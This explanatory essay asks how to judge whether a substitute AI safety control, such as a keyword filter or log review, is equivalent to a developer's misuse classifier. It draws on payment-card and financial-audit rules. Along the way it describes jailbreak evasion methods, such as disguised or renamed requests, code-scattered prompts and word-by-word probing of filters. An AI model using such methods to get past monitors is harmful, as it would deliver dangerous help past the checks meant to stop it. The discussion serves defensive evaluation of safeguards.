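# Judging Whether a Substitute AI Safety Control Is Equivalent to the One It Replaces

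## What a substitute safety control is and what "equivalent" can mean

A safety control for an AI model is a measure that stops people from using the model to cause harm, or that detects such use afterwards. A substitute control is one that an organisation runs in place of the control expected by a regulator, by the model's developer or under a contract. The control it stands in for is the replaced control. In cybersecurity, substitutes are called *compensating controls*. A glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, defines them as controls that an organisation uses in place of those in a baseline and that "provide equivalent or comparable protection". The entry does not explain how to test whether protection is equivalent or comparable.

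Suppose a company hosts and sells access to an AI model that another company developed and that has advanced knowledge of biology. On the developer's own service, a classifier (a second model that scores text for harmfulness) checks every conversation and blocks help with biological weapons. The hosting company does not have the classifier, so its engineers list a few hundred pathogens, toxins and laboratory terms and block every message that contains one. They tell customers that the service protects as well as the developer's does.

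The company is invented, but developers do leave such work to others. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two models that anyone can download and run, warns that some developers and enterprises will have to add safeguards to replicate the protections of OpenAI's service. The Chinese developer DeepSeek recommended in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that anyone who offers the model as a service build a risk control system like the one DeepSeek uses.

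### Keyword filters, classifiers and log review

A guardrail is software outside a model that checks the model's inputs or outputs and can block them. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, sorts them by whether they use fixed rules, trained classifiers, or a general language model acting as judge.

A keyword filter uses fixed rules to compare the user's message, the model's reply or both with a list of words and patterns, and blocks any match. It runs almost instantly, and anyone can read the list to see why a message was blocked. But it ignores meaning. If "anthrax" is on the list, the hosting company's filter blocks a vet who asks when to vaccinate cattle against anthrax, but allows a request that describes the bacterium without naming it. Wang and colleagues see the same weakness in rules used against jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get help that a model's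 safeguards should block. The rules become less reliable when an attack departs from known patterns.

After each turn, DeepSeek's software matches the user's query against a word list, but a match only marks the conversation as potentially unsafe. A language model then checks the marked conversation against eleven written standards, and the system retracts the conversation if it fails this check. A host that copied the list exactly but left out the language model's check would have a different control.

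A classifier produces a score instead of a match. Its makers train it on examples of harmful and harmless text, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system blocks the text. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) formalize this for a text *y* with score *S(y)* and threshold *τ*. The user receives *y* if *S(y)* ≤ *τ* and nothing otherwise. Lowering *τ* blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text, so a classifier's level of protection is undefined until someone sets the threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons misuse. In one experiment, they set the threshold so that the system refused 0.1% of a large public collection of chatbot conversations.

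What a classifier blocks depends heavily on its training examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that a host could download, with training examples developed from written rules. Each rule names the behaviour to block and the legitimate uses to allow, such as defensive analysis, journalism or high-level education.

Which text the classifier receives also matters. Anthropic's earlier system checked prompts and replies separately. Attackers got past it by scattering pieces of a request through computer code, or by having the model answer in riddles and code names. Cunningham and colleagues tried a single classifier that assesses the reply together with the prompt. In red-teaming, where people try to defeat a safeguard, serious breaches fell from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attack queries, though the lower figure rests on only two breaches.

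In log review, software or a sampling rule selects stored conversations for staff to read, and the company warns or suspends the user if staff confirm misuse. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes an arrangement in which authorised employees, once a manager has approved the request, open flagged prompts and replies on secured workstations and confirm or correct the software's judgement. Log review is attractive because it gives reviewers context. With a month of logs, a reviewer can notice that ten innocuous questions from three accounts together suggest misuse.

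Auditors separate controls by when they act. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's internal controls over financial reporting, preventive controls aim to stop errors or fraud from occurring, and detective controls aim to find errors or fraud that have already occurred. A keyword filter or classifier that blocks is preventive, and log review is detective. The technique alone does not determine which type a control is, since Anthropic runs some classifiers in real time to block and more powerful ones offline to identify possible jailbreaks.

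The difference matters more for dangerous knowledge than for bookkeeping. An accountant who finds a wrong entry before the accounts go out can usually correct it before it does any harm. If a reviewer discovers that the model explained a dangerous procedure the day before, they can close the user's account but cannot take back the explanation. DeepSeek's retraction falls in between, since a user may have read the answer before it disappears.

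### Detection, misses and false alarms

Suppose the hosting company tries its word list on 100 harmful attempts and 10,000 harmless messages, with these invented results:

| | List flags it | List lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful attempts the control catches, here 40%. The miss rate is the share it misses, 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic the control wrongly flags, here 200 in 10,000, or 2%.

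Precision, a separate measure, is the share of flags that are correct. Here it is 40 of 240, or about 17%. Precision falls sharply when harm is rare. If one message in 100,000 is harmful, ten million messages contain about 100 harmful ones, and the same list produces 40 correct flags and about 200,000 wrong ones.

Real word lists behave similarly. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project to keep hazardous biology out of a model's training data, compiled a list of 6,178 terms. The list caught 98% of the risky documents in the project's tests, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were risky. Scientific papers use technical terms openly, so the 98% is weak evidence of how well the list would catch users who hide their intent. Precision can be far worse on live conversations. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) audited a word list's hate-speech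 flags and found that 1.3% were correct.

All these rates depend on the choice of test messages. The classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam and 26% of those in a harder one. A host whose customers are working biologists has little reason to expect the lower figure. News events can also change the rate. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* mentions a live classifier that flagged harmless conversations about nuclear weapons after events in the Middle East drew attention to the subject.

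Detection rates can vary even more, depending on which requests are tested. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, prepared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, from indirect to blunt, with the same intent. The model under test answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne then set four guardrails so that each flagged 1% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests, nearly all of which the model refused anyway. It flagged only 4% of the indirect requests that the model answered, and the best of the four guardrails flagged 55% of them. A vendor could accurately report either 94% or 4% as Llama Guard 3's detection rate.

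### Three claims that share one word

When the hosting company calls its word list equivalent, it may mean that the list gives the same result for every message, blocking whatever the developer's classifier would block and passing everything else. This is true of an identical copy of the classifier run at the same threshold on other machines, but almost certainly false of a word list. A single message that the two controls handle differently would disprove it. Equal detection rates would not prove it, because two controls can each catch 90 of the same 100 attempts and miss a different ten.

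The company may instead mean that the list is worse by no more than a stated margin. Write *d*<sub>R</sub> for the detection rate of the replaced control and *d*<sub>S</sub> for that of the substitute, on the same attempts and with no more harmless traffic blocked. The claim is then

*d*<sub>R</sub> − *d*<sub>S</sub> ≤ *m*

where *m* is a margin that somebody fixed before the test. If the classifier catches 95% and *m* is 3 percentage points, a substitute has to catch at least 92%, with an allowance for chance that a non-inferiority test supplies. The word list, at 40%, falls 52 points short of that. Without a figure for *m* the claim has no content, because any shortfall can pass as "comparable". Even a small margin deserves a look from the other side: a fall from 95% to 92% raises the misses from 5 in 100 to 8.

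The company may instead mean that the list is weaker but the remaining risk is acceptable. This can be a good argument, for example if the company admits only a dozen hospital laboratories whose staff it has checked, or if the model is too weak in biology to help an attacker much. OpenAI made the second kind of argument for gpt-oss-120b. It trained a version of the model for misuse and concluded that even this version did not reach OpenAI's threshold for high biological capability. Such a finding helps establish how much protection a model needs, but not whether two controls are equally good.

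The reasons for accepting a risk can also turn out to be poor. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted the approximately 50,000 people with access, but Anthropic later reported that many of those vendors did not screen well enough to stop the attackers it had in mind.

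Only the same-result claim and the margin claim are claims of equivalence. An organisation that accepts a weaker control should admit that it is weaker, describe the remaining risk and find someone with the authority to accept that risk. Calling the control "equivalent" lets the organisation skip these steps, which is one reason the payment-card industry's rules require organisations to justify their substitutes in writing.

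### Why organisations substitute, and why the claim is hard to check

The control being replaced is often unavailable. Cunningham and colleagues built their classifiers from Anthropic's own Claude models. Their latest version adds probes, small detectors that work on the guarded model's internal activations, so a company that hosts a different model could not use the probes without modification.

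Cost is another reason, though it may not last. Anthropic's first classifiers added 23% to the compute needed to run the model, and the single classifier for prompts and replies used about 50% more compute than its predecessor. The team then ran a low-compute check on all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needed more, which cut compute use by a factor of 40 relative to the single classifier. The final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic. A host that ruled out a classifier because of its price in 2025 would have to recalculate.

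Speed pushes in the same direction. In the comparison by Kuamr and colleagues, the slowest language-model judges took more than eight seconds per message, while the quickest classifiers took less than a tenth of a second. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the fast products, but bias is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Log review faces a different obstacle, which is that many customers will not let a provider keep their conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues for keeping them because sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and a system that checks each exchange and then discards it cannot connect one exchange to another. Anthropic therefore introduced 30-day retention, but many customers in regulated industries had difficulty with the rule. Anthropic's new scheme lets customers keep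 the logs in their own cloud accounts, runs automated analysis on them and sends any flags to the customer's staff.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar scheme, in which OpenAI receives a signal about the type of activity but its employees do not see the conversation. Both schemes are substitutes for having a provider's staff read retained logs. Neither announcement includes a detection rate for the new arrangement or the old one.

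Such a rate would be hard to obtain from live traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* notes that conversations involving mental-health emergencies are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the reported figures significantly. If one message in 100,000 were harmful, a host that handles 100,000 messages a month would receive about a dozen harmful messages a year, and it would have no flags for the ones it missed. A clean record is therefore equally consistent with a good control and a poor one. The PCAOB addresses the same problem in accounting by requiring auditors to test a control directly and forbidding them to infer that it works because they found no misstatements.

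Attackers also adapt. Anyone can get past a word list by changing one word at a time until the message goes through. Classifiers take more effort to evade, but Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to keep finding ways. They measured how much two disguises reduced the quality of the model's help, and found that its score on hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one and to 49% under the other. They take the difference between the disguises as a sign that a persistent attacker could find one that lowers quality even less. A substitute that matches the replaced control against last year's attacks may therefore do worse against this year's, particularly if the developer keeps retraining its classifier while the host's list stays the same.

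The party that claims a substitute is equivalent usually gains from the claim. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Anthropic expected its retention rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk if competitors did not follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged that AI companies have no incentive to be honest about the risks of their technology, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). The hosting company is under the same pressure on a smaller scale. Its engineers wrote the word list, and they will also write the test unless somebody else does. A test made up of a hundred blunt requests full of listed words would produce a detection rate close to 100%.

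## How payment security tests a compensating control

PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards, requires organisations to justify a substitute control in writing. The current version, 4.0.1, is the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). Its twelve principal requirements range from firewalls and encryption to staff policies, and they apply to merchants, payment processors, banks and anyone else who stores, processes or transmits card data or could affect its security. The Council has published a worksheet for compensating controls since at least 2009. In the summer of 2026 the PCI Security Standards Council (2026) asked the industry whether version 4.0.1 needs revision.

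The Council writes the standard, but card brands such as Visa and the banks that handle merchants' card payments enforce it. They decide who has to comply and who has to prove it. In 2010, Visa required a yearly assessor's report from every merchant with more than six million Visa transactions a year, according to American Banker's *Many Merchants Rely On 'Compensating Controls' To Achieve PCI Compliance*. The assessor is usually a Qualified Security Assessor from an outside firm. They follow the testing procedures printed beside each requirement, such as examining records and interviewing staff, and write a Report on Compliance. Some organisations instead use a trained assessor from their own staff or complete a self-assessment questionnaire.

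An organisation that does not meet a requirement as written can still pass if it has a compensating control that satisfies Appendix B of the standard.

### Only for those who cannot comply

An organisation must show that it cannot meet the original requirement before anyone assesses the substitute. The PCI Security Standards Council accepts only "legitimate and documented technical or business constraints" as reasons. Lauren Holloway, its director of data security standards, said in an interview with the Council that the usual case is an old system or process that nobody can update to meet the requirement. A manager at the security company Thales told American Banker that a merchant that has taken cards for forty years may own systems that cannot encrypt data at all. Such a merchant might instead tightly restrict who can access the card data.

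Many other reasons do not qualify. *All About INFI*, a presentation by Council officials O'Connor and Bloomfield, excludes poor planning and "business convenience to please the customers". *PCI DSS Compensating Controls*, a guide by the assessment firm Compass IT Compliance, warns that assessors generally do not accept cost alone. An organisation that cites cost has to identify a technical or operational obstacle behind it.

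Suppose the hosting company with the word list had to meet this condition. If the developer will not license its classifier to anyone, the company has a constraint that it can document with a letter. If the company declines a licence because of the price, or because customers dislike the delay, it has a preference, and under the Council's rules it could not call the word list a compensating control, however well the list worked.

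### The criteria in Appendix B

A compensating control has to meet the *intent and rigour* of the original requirement. To find the intent, the organisation reads the objective that the Council prints under most requirements or, where there is none, the explanation of purpose printed alongside. For example, one requirement obliges certain organisations to promptly detect and fix failures of critical security systems, including firewalls, anti-malware software and automated log review. It has no objective, but the Council explains that slow detection gives attackers time to break into systems and steal card data. A substitute therefore has to reduce that time, whatever technique it uses.

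O'Connor and Bloomfield illustrate intent with an invented rule that staff must cycle to work five days a week to limit air pollution. Taking a company shuttle bus in bad weather counts as a compensating control, but riding a quad bike to work breaks the rule.

Appendix B does not define rigour, but its meaning can be inferred from the requirements. Organisations must have an approved outside vendor scan their internet-facing systems for weaknesses at least once every three months, fix what the vendor finds, and repeat the scan as needed to confirm the fix. A company that scanned its own systems once a year would share the intent of that rule but fall well short of its rigour. A host that replaced a classifier running on every conversation with a check on one in fifty would fall short in the same way.

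The substitute must also provide a *similar level of defence*, so that it "sufficiently offsets the risk" that the original requirement was meant to counter. The two controls are compared by how well they protect against that risk, so they need not resemble each other. The Council adds that a compensating control's effectiveness depends on its configuration, the controls around it and the environment, and that a given control will not be effective everywhere. A host therefore could not defend its word list by showing that an assessor had approved the same list at another company with different customers and a different model.

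Organisations most easily overlook the criterion that a compensating control must go *above and beyond* the standard's other requirements. They cannot make up for a missing control with controls that the standard already requires for the same item. The Council illustrates this with a password example.

Administrators often log in to a system over a network, and the standard requires their passwords to be encrypted in transit so that an attacker listening to the network cannot read them. Suppose an organisation cannot encrypt these passwords but locks an account after several wrong attempts and requires long, complex passwords. Both measures protect against guessing, but neither reduces the risk of interception. An attacker who has intercepted a password can enter it correctly the first time, however complex it is, without triggering the lockout. Even if the measures did reduce that risk,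 they would not qualify as compensating controls, because the standard already requires them for passwords.

A control that the standard requires in one area can compensate for a gap in another area where it is not mandatory. Compass gives the example of multi-factor authentication, a login that needs a second proof of identity. An organisation gets no credit for using it where the standard already requires it, but it may count elsewhere if it addresses the risk there.

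Organisations may also combine existing requirements with new controls. The Council's example concerns a flaw in a piece of software that an attacker could exploit through a network connection, where the vendor has not yet released an update. The organisation can compensate with three measures together:

- It divides its internal network into segments, so that an intruder in one part cannot freely reach the vulnerable system from there.
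- It lets only the devices that need the vulnerable connection use it, and identifies them by their network addresses.
- It monitors all traffic to that connection with software that detects or blocks intrusions.

The flaw remains, but far fewer machines can reach it. An attacker now has to take over a permitted device or forge its address, and then send an attack that the monitoring software does not recognise. Each measure covers a gap the others leave. With segmentation alone, every device in the same segment could still attack the system, and with only monitoring, any machine on the network could keep trying until one attempt went unnoticed.

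Both examples follow an attacker step by step through the remaining defences. The same exercise is quick for the hosting company. A user who describes a bacterium without naming it gets past the word list, and adding more names or suspending accounts after three blocked messages would not stop that user. The remedy for the missing patch is hard to copy because it depends on shutting out almost everyone, while a host that sells access to the public has to let in people who might attack. The host could restrict biology questions to laboratories it has checked, which would be its closest equivalent to a list of permitted devices.

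A compensating control must also *address the additional risk* that comes from not meeting the requirement. In the host's case, part of that risk is that nothing examines the meaning of a message any more, so the company would have to name the measure that deals with disguised requests. Unrelated security, such as stronger locks on the server room, would not count. Compass also lists a criterion that the control be commensurate with the additional risk. Version 4.0.1 of the standard does not include this criterion, so an organisation that works from a guide should check it against the standard.

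Lastly, the control must address the requirement *now and in the future*. If an organisation should have carried out a task two quarters ago and did not, no later measure makes up for it. Holloway says that the Council added this clarification in version 4.0 and never meant compensating controls to work retroactively. O'Connor and Bloomfield keep a separate category for lapses that an organisation has since corrected. In their clean-air example, an employee misses a day's cycling because of a puncture and then buys a repair kit. Compass applies the rule to shops that stop installing updates during a busy season. These shops can compensate with tighter access controls, more logging, alerts when files change and intrusion prevention, but these measures must be running when the updates stop. By the same reasoning, nothing that Anthropic introduced in April 2026 could have compensated for the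 months in which its classifiers did not run on contractor traffic.

The assessor re-evaluates every compensating control each year. Between assessments, the organisation needs processes that keep the control effective. The standard sets no expiry date, so a compensating control can last for years if the constraint persists and the control keeps passing.

### The worksheet

The organisation records its case on a form in Appendix C. According to Compass, it fills in a separate worksheet for each requirement that it cannot meet, even if the same control covers several of them. The form has six rows:

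| Row | What the organisation writes |
|---|---|
| Constraints | The technical or business reason why it cannot meet the requirement |
| Definition of compensating controls | What the substitute is, and how it addresses the original objective and any increased risk |
| Objective | What the original control was for, and which objective the substitute meets |
| Identified risk | Any additional risk from lacking the original control |
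| Validation | How it validated and tested the substitute |
| Maintenance | The processes and controls that keep the substitute in place |

The row on objectives is useful because it can show a reader the gap between two controls without a test. The organisation has to write down two objectives, and the Council does not require the substitute's objective to match the one printed in the standard. A host that filled in the row honestly might write "stop the model from giving help with biological weapons" for the classifier and "block messages that contain listed terms" for the word list.

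In the validation row, the organisation has to describe its tests, but the form prescribes no method, sample size or passing score. Compass reports that organisations skip the maintenance row most often. It recommends naming an owner for the control, watching change records so that nobody removes it unnoticed, and setting deadlines for fixing failed tests. It warns that vague descriptions lead to rejected worksheets. An organisation that relies on "enhanced logging", for instance, should explain how it produces the logs, who reads them and what happens after an alert.

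### The customized approach

Since version 4.0, organisations that could meet a requirement but would rather do something else have been able to use the customized approach, designing their own control to meet the objective printed under the requirement. They need no constraint to justify this choice, but the Council asks for much more evidence.

The organisation documents each control in a table called a controls matrix and carries out a targeted risk analysis, a written assessment of the risk for that one control. It then tests the control to prove that it works, and records what it tested, when, how and with what results. It keeps monitoring the control and collecting evidence that it remains effective. The organisation gives all of these records to the assessor.

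The printed testing procedures were written for the original control, so the assessor has to study the new one and derive, document and carry out suitable tests. The assessor then decides whether the new control meets the objective. The organisation and the assessor are expected to agree on that decision, and the organisation should understand beforehand what the assessor will test.

This approach is not allowed for some requirements, including the one on detecting security failures promptly. Organisations that assess themselves by questionnaire can use it only if they bring in an assessor. Organisations also cannot use a compensating control to make up for shortfalls in a customized one. Holloway's reason is that an organisation that designed its own control to meet an objective should not need a second control to meet it.

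A company may still use both routes for the same requirement on different machines. In Holloway's example, a company could meet a malware requirement with a compensating control on one type of server that cannot comply, a customized control on machines where it has developed its own way of catching new malware, and the standard method everywhere else.

The customized approach is the better model for testing an AI host's substitute control, even if the host can't obtain the classifier and would therefore have to use the compensating route. It starts from a stated objective and requires two parties to test the control. It assumes someone has written that objective down, as the Council has for most of its requirements. A developer that only tells its customers to "add safeguards" hasn't given them an objective to test against.

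### The 2026 guidance

In June 2026 the PCI Security Standards Council announced a supplement, *PCI DSS v4.x: Guidance for Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, because organisations often misunderstood both routes. An appendix contains completed examples of the forms. Such supplements explain the standard but cannot change its requirements.

The Council puts heavy weight on documentation. An assessor should be able to see from the documentation alone how the control meets its objective and deals with the risks. If it is incomplete, the assessor may be unable to confirm that the control works. Forvis Mazars' *PCI DSS*, a commentary by another assessment firm, notes that weak documentation can put an organisation's assessment at risk even when the control is well designed and in full operation. The opposite error, good documentation for a weak control, is more dangerous for AI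 safety, and better documentation alone does not prevent it.

The guidance also reserves the customized approach for "risk-mature" organisations, which have staff dedicated to risk management and can design, document, test and maintain their own controls. A small host whose engineers wrote a word list alongside their other work would not qualify.

The Council does not let an assessor who helped design or install a control assess it. The standard already set this rule for customized controls, and the guidance applies it to compensating ones too. Under such a rule, the host's engineers would still have to test their own list, but someone who had no part in writing it would have to judge whether it was good enough.

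Under the rule, assessors still face pressure because the organisation they assess pays them. The largest merchants spent an average of $225,000 a year on assessments in 2010, according to American Banker, and a tenth of them paid at least $500,000. An assessor who rejects a client's compensating control may lose that income. Compass also notes that many assessors treat the worksheet as a joint effort, in which the client supplies the substance and the assessor validates it. An assessor who helps a client explain a control can end up helping to design it.

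### How the rule works in practice

Organisations often use compensating controls. American Banker reported on a survey of 155 assessors by the Ponemon Institute and Thales. Only 2% of the largest merchants failed their assessments, but 41% relied on compensating controls. Larry Ponemon, the institute's chairman, expected "a lot more failures" if assessors had to apply the requirements strictly. He compared the practice to a professor letting a student take a failed exam home and change the answers.

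The comparison is unfair to a merchant whose substitute protects card data, but it would be fair to one whose assessor had approved a weak substitute. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the survey, because a pass looks the same whether the compensating control was good or bad.

More recent figures come from the *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) by Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security assessments. The report uses draft assessment reports to track the share of organisations that used at least one compensating control. That share was 37.5% in 2015, peaked at 41.8% in 2017, and was 17.6% in 2022 and 25.4% in 2023. The samples appear to be small, because the headline percentages fit groups of only 34 organisations in 2022 and 63 in 2023. If so, the latest rise is from six organisations to sixteen and could easily be chance. The figures still support the broader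 conclusion that substitution is routine, with between a sixth and two-fifths of organisations using a compensating control in any year.

Compensating controls are concentrated in a few requirements. In 2023, 15.9% of organisations used one for part of the requirement on secure systems and software, 9.5% for part of the requirement on user identification and 7.9% for part of the requirement on security testing. None used one for encryption of card data in transit. Verizon's *The state of compliance* (2022) reports that the largest increase in 2020 was for protecting software against known vulnerabilities, where 13.9% of organisations used a compensating control. The Council's example of the missing patch is therefore close to a common case. The order is different in O'Connor and Bloomfield's count of examples from a questionnaire for assessment firms, which has 123 examples for user identification,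 68 for stored card data and 45 for secure systems.

Verizon does not regard heavier use of compensating controls as a bad sign in itself, though it notes that they take extra work to design, document and validate. Its figures on maintenance are more concerning. When assessors made an interim check some months before the final assessment in 2023, only 14.3% of organisations had every required control in place, although nearly all had passed before. Verizon partly blames the work of moving to version 4.0. The lapses affected controls of every kind, so they do not show that compensating controls fail more often than others, but they suggest that a yearly assessment is weak evidence of whether controls stay in place between assessments.

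Each year Verizon measures full compliance, the share of controls not in place, and the use of compensating controls. These figures show how often assessors see substitutes, but very little about how good the substitutes are. We could tell whether Appendix B works if we knew what share of compensating controls assessors reject, or how data thefts compare at organisations with and without such controls.

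### How similar is similar?

The Council's central demand is that a substitute provide a similar level of defence, but Appendix B does not state how to measure that level, how far below the original a substitute may fall, or how much testing is enough. Its wording also allows two different judgements. An assessor who concentrates on "similar level of defense" will compare the substitute with the original control, which resembles making a margin claim without stating the margin. An assessor who concentrates on "sufficiently offsets the risk" may ask only whether the remaining risk is tolerable, which comes close to accepting a weaker control.

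O'Connor and Bloomfield's shuttle bus example has the same problem. A bus pollutes more than a bicycle, yet they accept it without setting a limit on its emissions. Few people would object to one bus for fifty employees, but the example doesn't show how to judge ten half-empty buses.

According to Verizon's 2024 report, version 4.0 has little or no coverage of explicit requirements for evaluating control effectiveness, or of metrics for the strength of controls. The customized approach narrows the gap by requiring both the organisation and the assessor to test the control. But they test it against an objective stated in words, and they still have to agree on which results meet it.

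This silence can reasonably be defended, because the standard covers locks, passwords, software updates and staff training, and no single unit could express the strength of them all. Much also depends on a control's surroundings, which an assessor on site can judge better than a committee can in advance. The defence is weaker for AI filters, because a tester can run the original and the substitute on the same harmful attempts and count how many each one catches.

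Suppose the developer's classifier catches 95% of those attempts, and the host replaces its word list with an open-source classifier that catches 85%. One assessor could cite Appendix B to approve the open-source classifier because it catches nearly nine-tenths as many attempts as the developer's. Another could cite the same appendix to reject it because it misses three times as many, 15 in 100 rather than 5.

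## How financial auditors decide whether one control makes up for another

Unlike those two assessors, financial auditors have a sum of money above which a failure matters. Larger companies listed in the United States need an outside auditor's opinion on their internal controls as well as on their accounts. These controls are the procedures that keep the accounts reliable, such as a manager's approval of each payment. Auditors follow AS 2201, a standard issued by the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Amendments that take effect on 15 December 2026 do not change the rules described here.

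Auditors call a missing or broken control a *deficiency*. The deficiency is in design if a necessary control is absent, or if the control would miss its objective even when everyone followed it. It is in operation if the design is sound but staff do not carry it out properly, or lack the authority or competence to do so. The hosting company's word list is deficient in design, because disguised requests get through even though the software compares every message exactly as the engineers intended. Anthropic's failure to run its classifiers on contractor traffic looks more like a deficiency in operation.

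The auditor then decides how severe the deficiency is. It is a *material weakness* if there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will not prevent, or detect in time, a material misstatement. A misstatement is material if the error or falsification is big enough to matter to investors. An auditor who finds even one material weakness must issue an adverse opinion, telling shareholders that the company's controls are not effective. Companies therefore have a strong reason to point to another control that would have caught the error.

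### The precision test

Under paragraph .68 of AS 2201, the auditor should take such compensating controls into account, but a control counts only if it is precise enough to stop or catch a material misstatement. Precision here means roughly the smallest error that the control would reliably catch. This differs from a classifier's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct.

Suppose a manufacturer requires a manager to approve every supplier invoice, and the auditor finds that one factory skipped the approvals all year. An error of $200,000 would be material to this company. The finance director argues the gap is harmless because every month the controller (the head of accounting) compares the factory's spending with its budget and investigates any difference above $500,000.

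If a clerk records a $300,000 invoice twice in March and everything else is on budget, the variance is $300,000. The controller does not look into it, and a material error enters the accounts. Bigger errors can also go undetected. If the duplicate is for $600,000 but the factory spent $250,000 under budget that month, the variance is only $350,000.

Lowering the threshold to $200,000 would not fix the review, because errors of $150,000 in two different months add up to $300,000 and neither triggers an investigation. In the worst case, a similar error recurs every month, and the undetected total can approach 12 times the monthly threshold by the end of the year. To keep that total under $200,000, the controller would have to investigate every monthly variance above about $16,700. Comparing cumulative spending since January with the cumulative budget would catch the build-up even with a much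 higher threshold, although real savings could still hide an error.

The hosting company could make the same mistake with log review. Suppose its staff read an account's conversations only if the software flags more than twenty messages in a month, and five answers are enough to explain a dangerous procedure. Even if the software flagged every message, a user could get the procedure four times in a month without anyone reading the conversations.

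A compensating control can also be precise but miss some of the risks that the original control covered. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), which reports on inspections of audit firms, describes an audit of a company with deficient controls over its sales. The audit team did not notice that the compensating controls did not address all the risks of inaccurate or unauthorised orders and prices. A control that matches each invoice to a price list, for instance, would catch a price that was wrong by a cent but would still pass an order that nobody had authorised. An auditor therefore has to list what the original control was meant to catch before judging how precise the substitute is.

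An opinion article in the trade magazine CFO argues that a less precise review may be good enough where the risk of material misstatement is lower. This is reasonable advice for designing controls, but a compensating control must still meet paragraph .68. If a material error is not reasonably possible, the deficiency is not a material weakness and needs no compensation. Otherwise, the compensating control has to be able to catch the error.

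### Compensation is not equivalence

A compensating control that passes the precision test makes a deficiency less severe but doesn't remove it. The manufacturer's approvals might have caught a duplicate invoice for $5,000, but a compensating review doesn't need to catch it. The auditor must still report every deficiency to management in writing, and must also tell the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, about any serious enough to merit their attention. In terms of the hosting company's three possible claims, the auditor accepts a weaker control and states how much weaker it may be.

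AS 2201 recognises that different controls can achieve the same objective. A small company with too few accounting staff to divide duties between them may adopt alternative controls. The auditor then evaluates whether those controls are effective, not whether they resemble a large company's.

NIST's phrase "equivalent or comparable protection" measures a substitute against the protection the missing control would have given, whereas the PCAOB's test measures it against the size of error that would do damage. An older definition, in NIST's glossary entry for *compensating security control*, uses the same wording for a safeguard that replaces one in NIST's low, moderate or high baseline (its recommended sets of controls).

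If the developer's classifier missed half of all disguised requests, a filter that missed the same half would be equivalent to it but could still leave an unacceptable risk. A host that calls a substitute "compensating" should therefore specify whether it compared the substitute with the original control or with an acceptable level of risk.

### Severity without a known error

Under paragraph .64, an auditor rates a deficiency by asking if a control failure is reasonably possible and how large a misstatement it could cause. The rating does not depend on any misstatement having occurred. The deficiency is therefore no less severe even if the auditor checked a sample of the factory's invoices and found nothing wrong.

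The auditor judges the possible size of a misstatement from the amounts exposed to the deficiency and the volume of transactions. If the factory recorded only $150,000 of invoices all year, it cannot have overstated them by $200,000. It could have understated them by more, because nobody knows the total of the invoices it left out. The auditor does not have to express the likelihood of a misstatement as a percentage. The auditor also has to consider deficiencies together, because several minor ones that affect the same account can add up to a material weakness.

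By this reasoning, the hosting company could not call the hole in its word list minor just because no customer had exploited it yet. The hole's severity would depend on how easily a user could get past the list, how much information the model could provide and how many people have access.

### What counts as evidence that a control works

An auditor also needs evidence that the compensating control does what the company claims. Paragraph .50 ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most. The examples are invented.

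| Test | The controller's monthly review | The host's word list |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the controller how the review works | Ask the engineers what the list blocks |
| Observation | Watch the controller review one month | Watch the software block a message |
| Inspection | Read the marked-up reports and the notes on each variance | Read the list and the records of blocked messages |
| Re-performance | Recalculate several months' variances, investigate the large ones and compare the results | Apply the list independently to stored messages and compare the results |

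Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. The controller may describe the procedure in the manual rather than what happens in a busy month, may wrongly believe that the budget report includes every invoice, and has an interest in the answer. The stronger tests depend less on the controller's word, but they also have limits. People tend to take more care when an auditor is watching, and a signature on a report does not prove that anyone reviewed it.

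If the risk is low, inquiry alone may be enough for an auditor who tested a control in September to conclude that it still worked in December. PCAOB inspectors report that some audit teams did not make even this inquiry.

Re-performance, which here means applying the word list to old messages again, would confirm that the software works as its engineers intended. It would not reveal the flaw in the design, because the filter would repeat its mistakes. To find that flaw, a tester has to write new harmful requests that avoid the listed words.

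The auditor needs more evidence about a control when more could go wrong. The factors in paragraph .47 include the size of the errors the control is meant to stop, the account's history of errors, recent changes in the transactions, and how far the control relies on other controls. The auditor also considers the competence and turnover of the staff who run the control and how much judgement it takes. The controller's review does poorly on several of these factors because it relies on one person's judgement and on reports that somebody else produces.

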